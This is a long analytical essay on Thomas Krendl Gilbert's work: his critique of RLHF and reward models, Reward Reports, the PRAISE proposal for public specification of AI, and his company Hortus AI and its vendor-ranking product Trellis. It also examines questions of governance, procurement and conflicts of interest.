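Companies also have a reason to disclose as little as possible. The white paper describes Reward Reports as "design receipts" that people harmed by a system could use in court. It also calls for regulators to rely on them, and sets a long-term goal of requiring algorithm designers to be certified by public authorities, much as civil engineers are. A company's lawyers would probably advise against writing a frank report unless the law required one.

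### How chatbots inherited a theory of preference

The question of rewards is harder for chatbots because no engineer writes the reward function by hand. In RLHF, a language model usually produces two answers to the same prompt, and a worker picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores any piece of text. They then use RL to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

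The reward model learns by minimising

L = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

where the two r's are its scores for the answers. If it gives the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it gives them the other way round, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the chosen answer's score up. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print the two scores in the opposite order, which would favour the rejected answer and is presumably a slip.

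Suppose 60 of 100 workers prefer blunt advice and 40 prefer gentle advice. The loss is lowest when the blunt answer scores about 0.41 higher. The minority's preferences make this gap smaller, but a language model trained to maximize the score will still tend to be blunt with everyone.

The paper, also known as *Entangled Preferences*, is a history of the ideas that made this procedure seem natural. It starts with Aristotle, who assumed that people have preferences. In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic* advised readers to consider both the likelihood and the size of a good or an evil. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and in 1931 Frank Ramsey's work put such ideas into numbers. RLHF inherited this tradition's assumption that any preference can be measured.

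The word "reward" came from psychologists such as Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner, who studied how animals learn. Much of the mathematics came from control engineering, where Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to calculate the best sequence of actions in a system whose rules stay fixed. Engineers in that field usually had a clear target, such as using as little energy as possible. RLHF took two more assumptions from these sources, that a higher score means better behaviour and that a best solution exists. Both are sensible when controlling a motor, but it's much less clear what the best answer to a question about grief would be.

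Economists supplied the link between preferences and scores. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, a single numerical scale can represent them. Their theorem covers only one person, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining many people's rankings can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions. John Harsanyi avoided this problem by assuming that one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, and Lambert and colleagues place CHAI's work in his tradition. Other economists doubted the whole approach. Albert Hirschman pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wants to quit.

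Lambert and colleagues think that RLHF developers mostly skipped these disputes and built answers to them into everyday practice. Developers assume that choices between pairs of answers capture what people value, and that one model can stand in for many people. They also assume that a worker's taste doesn't shift after hours of labelling, and that the reward model contains no preferences except those in the data they collected. The last assumption is doubtful because developers usually build the reward model from a language model that already has biases. According to the paper, reward models agreed with people only about 60–75% of the time. A disagreement about medical advice could count as much as one about food.

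The history explains where the assumptions came from but doesn't show which ones do damage. The paper contains no experiment, and a crude reward score might still produce a helpful chatbot. Developers in 2023 judged reward models by whether the final product improved. Lambert and colleagues object that reward models stay private, whereas outsiders can at least test a chatbot for faults. They want companies to release more reward models, check how they score harmful text, and use Reward Reports to compare the instructions given to workers with the changes in the chatbot. Hortus AI's PRAISE proposal later took up the criticism of RLHF.

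By the time this paper appeared in October 2023, Gilbert listed the New York Academy of Sciences as his affiliation. Lambert's later book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cites their history alongside research on how to handle disagreement between the people who give feedback. That research includes a paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, which argues that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, should guide alignment.

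### Goals, limits and public health

Gilbert also worked on optimisation that had nothing to do with learning from rewards. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, examine the ordinary mathematical practice of choosing a goal, setting limits and calculating the best decision. They identify six problems that people neglect:

- leaving out a value or putting it in the wrong place
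- treating connected decisions as separate
- ignoring people with different goals
- measuring badly
- relying on careless approximations
- using the word "optimal" to justify a decision

The most useful part of the paper distinguishes a goal from a limit. A city could let private companies run its transport for profit, as long as they provide a minimum level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or it could ask a public agency to provide as much access as its budget allows. Both plans take account of access and money, but a company that maximises profit has no reason to exceed the required minimum. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about housing. If a developer must include some rent-stabilised flats, the "optimal" building will probably contain exactly that number. It can also be a mistake to treat a limit as the only goal, since a carmaker that cared only about safety would never let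 its cars be driven.

With Nathaniel Lubin, Gilbert applied similar concerns to social media. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) argue that content moderation can deal with "acute harms" but not with effects spread across a whole society, such as worse mental health or declining trust. A platform can have these effects even if no post breaks a rule. Drawing on the history of public health, they propose that platforms measure these effects repeatedly as part of product design. Companies could adopt the method voluntarily, or governments could require it.

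### *The Retort*

In 2023 Gilbert and Lambert started a podcast, *The Retort*, and they were still releasing episodes in February 2025. They tried to discuss AI from outside both the safety camp, which Gilbert knew well from his years at CHAI, and the ethics camp. The hosts compare AI research to alchemy, and a retort is both a sharp reply and the glass vessel that alchemists used for distilling. Their RLHF paper, also from 2023, makes a similar criticism, that researchers had not properly documented how deep RL methods succeed.

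## What is Hortus AI, and what does he do there?

By late 2023 Gilbert was working for the New York Academy of Sciences, where he advised a new initiative called AI and Society. He mentored postdoctoral researchers, ran a weekly research seminar and planned public programmes, according to the Academy's *Staff Spotlight*, an undated interview. In his second week he testified to the New York City Council about AI in public schools. Schools were asking whether to ban chatbots and how to mark students' work. Gilbert thought they should also use the occasion to ask what education is for.

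In May 2024 the Academy hosted a workshop on finetuning, the extra training that shapes how a general-purpose model behaves. Researchers, policy specialists and open-source advocates discussed how to open finetuning to public scrutiny and hold developers accountable for it. Hortus AI built its main proposal, PRAISE, from that discussion, as Gilbert and Jiri Rutner explain in *AI of, by, and for the People*. Rutner manages homelessness programmes in the San José city manager's office. The article appeared on the blog of the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of public agencies that share advice on AI.

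The company was founded in 2024, according to *Hortus AI*, a listing on the jobs site Built In SF. It launched publicly in February 2025 with a press release and a policy paper, and Gilbert discussed it on *The Retort*. Lambert's notes for *The Retort AI Podcast* describe the company's mission as making AI "accountable to local communities". *Hortus* is Latin for "garden", and Gilbert calls PRAISE a trellis on which public values can grow.

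### A public that only supplies data

Gilbert objects that RLHF only lets people choose between answers, while the company decides everything else. In the policy paper *A Sustainable Path for AI Development to Empower Communities* (2025), he argues that RLHF treats the public as a "passive data source". Companies collect preferences to serve their own technical and financial goals, and the people who supply those preferences have no real influence over what the AI is for. For example, a worker might pick the kinder of two replies about an eviction notice, but nobody asks whether a housing office should use a chatbot to answer such questions.

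Gilbert and Rutner divide the complaint into three problems:

- **Context.** Finetuning adds up the preferences of individual consumers, but people care about autonomy, privacy and equity as citizens.
- **Use.** Developers finetune most models on feedback from small groups and then release them to the whole world at once.
- **Disclosure.** Outsiders can't see enough to explain a model's decisions, while financial incentives and non-disclosure agreements hold back the scientists best placed to study it.

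They go too far when they call finetuning "blind" to civic values. A worker comparing two answers can prefer the one that protects someone's privacy, and a company can tell its workers to do so. But the worker is still following the company's instructions, and probably doesn't live in the town where the chatbot will be used.

Gilbert and Rutner also make an economic argument. They report that only 35% of Americans trust the companies that build and sell AI tools, and they call this dwindling support a market failure that local governments could help fix. Their examples include Cruise, a self-driving car company that lost the trust of residents in Austin and San Francisco, and Google, whose Gemini model produced offensive outputs that went viral in February 2024. Cruise is the better example, because its cars got in the way of people who had never bought a ride. Low trust alone isn't a market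 failure in the economist's sense, and people often keep using products from companies they distrust. A company might therefore face less pressure to accept PRAISE than Gilbert and Rutner suggest.

### Four steps, and who takes them

At present, companies decide how an AI system should work and also check that it works that way. PRAISE would give the first job to the public and hold companies accountable for the second. Gilbert sets out four steps:

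1. **Distill:** a public body writes a specification of what the AI is for.
2. **Disclose:** the public side decides what it needs to know about the system's capabilities, risks and trade-offs, and the vendor provides that information.
3. **Deliberate:** the public decides how to proceed.
4. **Deploy:** the vendor puts the system into service in a way that meets the public's goals.

The steps form a loop, so experience with the system can change the specification. Much of this appeared earlier in *Hard Choices* and Reward Reports. The main difference is that in PRAISE a public body acts first and the developer responds, whereas in the earlier proposals developers consulted the public or wrote the report.

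City chatbots show why this might matter. Route Fifty (2026) reported that the word "homelessness" triggers a request for city services in Denver's chatbot, while someone loaded Winter Haven's with talking points about removing encampments. It also reported that most city managers can't say who configured their chatbot or what that person assumed.

Here is an illustration of how PRAISE could handle such a choice. The city and all the details are invented.

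A city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about local services. Officials meet with shelter staff, people who have slept rough and households near the main park. The groups disagree about what the chatbot should do when somebody mentions a tent in the park. Some want it to send a cleaning crew, and others want it to offer the person in the tent a bed. The city's specification requires the chatbot to ask first whether anyone needs help, and allows it to pass a report to the police only if someone is in danger. The chatbot must also work equally well in English and Vietnamese.

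The city then asks the vendor how long it stores conversations, who rated the answers used in finetuning, and how the chatbot does on 200 questions written by shelter staff. The vendor reports that the chatbot answers 180 (90%) correctly in English but only 140 (70%) in Vietnamese. The chatbot therefore doesn't meet the specification.

At a public meeting, residents consider waiting for a better version, launching in English only, or launching in both languages with a staff member checking the Vietnamese answers. They choose the last option, the council pays for the staff, and the vendor launches the chatbot. Two months later, people complain that it keeps sending them to a full shelter, so the city changes the specification to require a check for free beds.

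Gilbert would say the system worked here, because the complaint changes what the chatbot has to do. From a thumbs-down button, the vendor would have learned that the answer was bad, but not that the city wanted a different service. The example is also an easy case, because the vendor can probably meet the specification by changing the chatbot's instructions and connecting it to a list of beds. Turning the city's wishes into training for the underlying model would be much harder, and Gilbert and Rutner don't explain how that would work.

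### Jane Jacobs at the City Council

On 19 February 2025, the day after the policy paper came out, Gilbert testified to the New York City Council about police surveillance. citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Thomas Gilbert, Founder and CEO of Hortus AI* has the transcript, in which "Hortus" comes out as "Fortis" and "Cortis". He supported three bills:

- Intro 168 would require the police to evaluate and report on the private surveillance technologies they use.
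- Intro 233 would require regular written audits of their use of facial recognition, with the findings widely shared.
- Intro 480 would keep the department's required statements on the impact and use of its technologies continuously open to view.

Gilbert built the speech around Robert Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York, and Jane Jacobs, the writer who opposed him. "Moses thought surveillance could make the public safe," he said. "Jacobs knew it was the other way around." Jacobs thought a safe street needed a clear line between public and private space, people watching it, and a sidewalk in regular use. Gilbert matched these conditions to the bills in order.

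The comparison works well for the first two bills. A report on private technologies shows where a company's role in policing begins, and an audit puts eyes on the police. The link between continuous disclosure and a busy sidewalk is less clear. Still, the speech makes clear that Gilbert doesn't consider even an accurate face recognition system safe unless people outside the police department can watch how officers use it. He had made the same point about Amazon's Rekognition in 2019.

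He also told the council that chatbots would need even closer oversight, and offered to work with city officials on ways to audit AI systems. The company he was presenting hoped to help provide the public oversight he was arguing for.

### Advice for buyers, and a product to go with it

Gilbert has also taught public employees how to buy AI, in workshops for InnovateUS, which offers free training to people in government. According to an undated InnovateUS summary of one session, he opened with failures such as Air Canada's chatbot, which promised refunds under a policy the airline never intended to honour. He then distinguished chatbots from agents, which can act on someone's behalf. A chatbot may give a resident bad information, but an agent doing legal work could change the resident's legal position.

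His main advice was that trust in AI depends mostly on the vendor. A city can't judge a system from a sales demonstration, so it needs a vendor that will provide evidence and take responsibility for the results. He recommended outside audits that test a system on different groups of people, assessments of likely harm before launch, and documents such as model cards and datasheets. He also told communities to define their problems before looking for products.

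This is sensible advice for an office with few technical staff. It is also more modest than Gilbert's research, which had proposed Reward Reports because model cards leave too much out. A city that follows the workshop's list could still miss a change the vendor makes a month after the sale.

On 30 October 2025, Gilbert gave an InnovateUS workshop that also introduced his own product, Hortus Trellis. InnovateUS's *Smarter AI Procurement* (2025) describes Trellis as a platform that ranks AI vendors by how well they serve public interests, much as the American magazine *Consumer Reports* rates household products. Trellis is supposed to help with the early stages of a purchase by providing documents from vendors and ways to hold vendors accountable.

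Hortus AI claims that its marketplace matches more than 2,000 AI tools with over 750 uses in fields such as housing, health care and criminal justice, according to Built In SF. According to a job advertisement on Built In's *Software Engineering* page, Trellis entered open beta, a public trial, "this fall" in partnership with the GovAI Coalition. This was presumably autumn 2025, since the job was due to start in January 2026. The full public launch was still to come.

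The rankings may not be very thorough. Two thousand tools and 750 uses make 1.5 million possible pairs. If only one pair in a hundred made sense, Hortus AI would still have 15,000 to assess, and would have to reassess them as vendors updated their tools. *Consumer Reports* buys products and tests them in laboratories. A small company could not do that for thousands of AI tools, so Trellis probably relies heavily on what vendors disclose. The rankings could still save a city a lot of time, but they would be closer to a well-organised catalogue than to independent testing.

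Trellis also covers less of PRAISE than its name suggests. It helps with disclosure and comparison after a company has built a tool, whereas under PRAISE, the public would say what the tool is for before it is built. Rankings could eventually push vendors in that direction if enough agencies used them to decide what to buy.

### Who speaks for the public?

Gilbert's term for who acts changes over the four steps. In the policy paper, "a public entity" writes the specification, "the public stakeholder" decides what vendors must disclose, and "the public" chooses the way forward. In practice, the first two are likely to be a government office, while "the public" could mean anything from a council vote to a small public meeting.

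Gilbert and Rutner argue for relying on governments because companies seek a return on investment, while governments exist to meet citizens' needs. But the New York police are a public body too, and Gilbert wanted the council to supervise them more closely. If the police department were the "public entity" buying face recognition, it could write the specification under PRAISE. The proposal therefore needs a rule about which public body acts for whom, and its four steps don't include one.

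A project in Boston shows the same difficulty from the residents' side. A neighbourhood group in Dorchester, fed up with the city government's misperceptions of the area, helped create a chatbot called On the Porch, which draws on city data and local meetings. Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia (2025) describe the project in *Making AI Work for the Public*, a report from RethinkAI, a coalition that runs AI pilots with cities and community groups. The residents wanted their own source of information to argue with city hall on more equal terms. If the city had specified the chatbot for them, it might have repeated the view of Dorchester they objected to.

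Gilbert and Rutner acknowledge that overlapping jurisdictions can make working within a single framework "challenging, if not impossible". Police departments often answer to a city, health and human services to a county, and courts to a state or the federal government. They reply that PRAISE encourages coordination across all these levels, but this is more a hope than a mechanism. In the invented city above, the county might run the shelters and refuse to share its list of free beds. The chatbot would then still send people to a full shelter, whatever the city wrote in the specification.

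### Can a city make an AI company listen?

Gilbert and Rutner acknowledge that one city is a small customer for a company that sells worldwide, and that local governments lose skilled staff and can't easily raise pay to replace them. They want cities to act together through the GovAI Coalition. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, San José had the idea for the coalition in 2023 while asking companies for more information about privacy and data use. By October 2025 more than 800 agencies had joined, and Kleiman and colleagues write that membership gives agencies the leverage to negotiate for their residents.

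Shared forms and contracts are a realistic use of that leverage. In February 2025 the coalition and a company called Pavilion launched the AI Contract Hub, which is meant to make it easier for agencies to buy AI (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). The coalition also has an AI FactSheet, which agencies can use to compare systems intended for the same job. A vendor can fill in a form without changing its product. Changing what a model is for takes much more work, and the coalition's 800 members may each want something different.

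Many cities also lack the staff to write a good specification. Officials told Kleiman and colleagues that cities are short of technical talent, and one professor complained that city halls are so understaffed that even defining a project takes time. PRAISE calls for these offices to consult residents, question vendors and monitor the results. Hortus AI could do some of that work for them, which is presumably its business opportunity.

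The law may also be an obstacle. In a GovAI Coalition Q&A, someone from Portland said the city's procurement team had advised that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to vendors. An Oregon city would need to know whether it could use a private ranking before it asked vendors to compete.

PRAISE looks most workable for products like city chatbots, where vendors compete for the contract and adapt an existing model for each customer. It's much less likely to influence how a large AI company trains the underlying model. Gilbert's criticism of RLHF concerns that training, so cities could adopt PRAISE widely and still leave much of the original problem unsolved.

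### Selling to governments while ranking their suppliers

Hortus AI is in an awkward position. Gilbert told the New York council that it gives governments tools to build and introduce AI, and it also ranks the vendors they might buy from. He teaches officials what to look for in a vendor and has a product that evaluates vendors for them. This doesn't make the advice bad, but officials should know whether Hortus AI earns money from the vendors it ranks, and whether it ever ranks tools that compete with its own services.

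The company's listings on Built In don't specify who pays for Trellis. The term "marketplace" makes this question more pressing, since marketplaces often charge sellers. Gilbert and Rutner don't address the conflict in their article either, but Gilbert's own principles suggest how to handle it. Hortus AI could produce what amounts to a Reward Report on Trellis by publishing how it calculates rankings and who pays it, logging each change, and giving vendors and residents a way to object.

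The people who have endorsed the work are not entirely independent of Gilbert. RethinkAI cosigned the PRAISE paper, and he sits on RethinkAI's Civic AI Advisory Trust. Neil Kleiman, who co-wrote the RethinkAI report, moderated the October workshop on Trellis.

### Customers, money and his present post

No city is publicly known to have taken an AI system through all four steps of PRAISE. The job advertisement on Built In lists the City of Boston among Gilbert's past collaborations and partnerships, but includes no details of the work or whether Boston paid Hortus AI. RethinkAI ran pilots in Boston, New York and San José, but names other partners in its accounts of them. The strongest sign of use is the open beta with the GovAI Coalition, though Hortus AI hasn't said how many agencies took part or what they bought as a result.

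GetLatka's *How Hortus AI CEO Thomas Krendl Gilbert grew Hortus AI to $660K* puts revenue at $660,000 in 2025, with six staff and no outside investment, but gives no customer count. GetLatka mixes company-reported figures with its own estimates. Built In lists zero employees, and the Hortus AI job advertisement there is for a part-time engineer for up to 20 hours a week over four months, possibly for academic credit. Hortus AI is clearly small, but the revenue figure needs better support.

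Gilbert was chief executive of Hortus AI on 6 November 2025, when he spoke at the GovAI Coalition's summit in San José about how to read an AI FactSheet. Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* (2025) gives that title and describes the company as "building the Consumer Reports for AI tools". GetLatka also lists him as chief executive and gives a staff count "as of 2026", but its profile is undated and could easily be out of date. As of December 2026, no later dated source appears to confirm that he still holds the job.
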